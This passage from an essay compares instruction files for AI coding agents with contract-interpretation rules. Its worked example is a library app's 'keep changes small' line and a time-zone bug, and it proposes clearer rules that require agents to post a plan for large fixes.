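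An omission does matter in some cases. Under the comments on section 2-202, a court must keep out evidence of an extra term if the parties would "certainly" have included it in the document had they agreed to it. A similar rule is reasonable for instruction files. If the library's file listed six folders under the heading "Folders agents must not edit", an agent could fairly assume that it was allowed to edit a seventh. Developers should therefore be careful with lists that look complete.

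The comparison has limits. A party relying on a trade usage has to prove it exists, and the usage binds only those who knew of it or should have. In the Nanakuli case, the two sides could argue about the custom before a jury, and the dispute lasted seven years, from the price rise to the appeal. An agent has to work out the local practice within minutes, usually with nobody presenting the other side.

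Existing code is also a less reliable guide to a team's norms than it looks. It contains old mistakes as well as deliberate choices, as in the projects that broke their own architecture rules from the start. And it can't show what a team chooses to leave alone. For example, no file in the repository shows that the library's team avoids changing the login page in the week when schools register new readers.

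### "Keep changes small"

Many teams want agents to keep changes small because small changes are easier to review properly and less likely to break something unrelated. Suppose an agent asked to correct a spelling mistake also reformats twelve files, so the library's developers add the line "Keep changes small". A month later, a developer reports that reminder emails show the wrong time in summer.

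The agent finds that the database stores times without a time zone, and that thirty files convert them, some correctly and some not. It could add an hour in the email code, a one-line change that would fix the reported problem until the clocks change. A correct fix would put the conversion in one shared function and change all thirty files to use it.

Agents already tend towards fixes that are too narrow. He et al. labeled some of their requirements "scope generalization", meaning that the fix must cover cases beyond the one in the bug report. GPT-5.5 fixed the reported bug in 87.1% of these tasks, its best result for any type of requirement, but only 63.0% of those fixes also met the wider requirement. For GPT-5.4-mini, the second figure was 46.3%. An instruction to keep changes small could easily make this worse. The Django bug is also a warning, because the first fix was about as small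 as a fix can be and passed every test.

All four premises apply to this rule. The developers couldn't have listed every bug that justifies a large change. They wrote the line because of one annoying pull request, and would recognise a change as too small only when they saw the extra hour in the email code. "Small" doesn't specify whether thirty one-line edits are small, or whether the rule still applies when a small fix would be wrong. And since the file has a line requiring small changes but none requiring complete fixes, an agent could conclude that the team cares more about size than completeness.

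The replies work fairly well here, however. Programmers who ask for small changes normally mean that a change should contain nothing unrelated to its purpose, and a model has seen this usage many times in training. The project's history may also show how the team has handled large fixes, perhaps as a series of pull requests. Read together with these practices, as section 1-303 requires for a contract, the line means "as small as a complete fix allows". This reading permits the thirty-file change but not the twelve reformatted files.

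The agent couldn't read the instruction that way if the developers had written "Never change more than five files". A program could easily check compliance with this version, but the rule would forbid the correct fix. The agent should then stop and explain the conflict, because it has no authority to waive an explicit limit.

After the first bad fix, a reviewer could turn the objection into a better rule:

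```
- Leave out edits that the task does not need.
- Fix the cause of a bug, even if that takes a large change.
- If a fix touches more than ten files, post a plan
  and wait for a reply before you edit anything.
```

These lines give the right result for the email bug and the spelling mistake, and they are hardly longer than the original. The agent must still judge what a task needs and what counts as the cause. The time zone bug has at least two possible causes, the scattered conversions and the database that stores times without a zone, and fixing the database would be a far larger job.

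The last line helps most with what the developers haven't written down. Suppose another team will replace the calendar next month, including 24 of the 30 files. A colleague who knew this would fix only the six that are staying. Nothing in the repository mentions the replacement, so the agent would probably plan to change all 30. When it posts the plan, somebody who knows about the new calendar can tell it which six to change.
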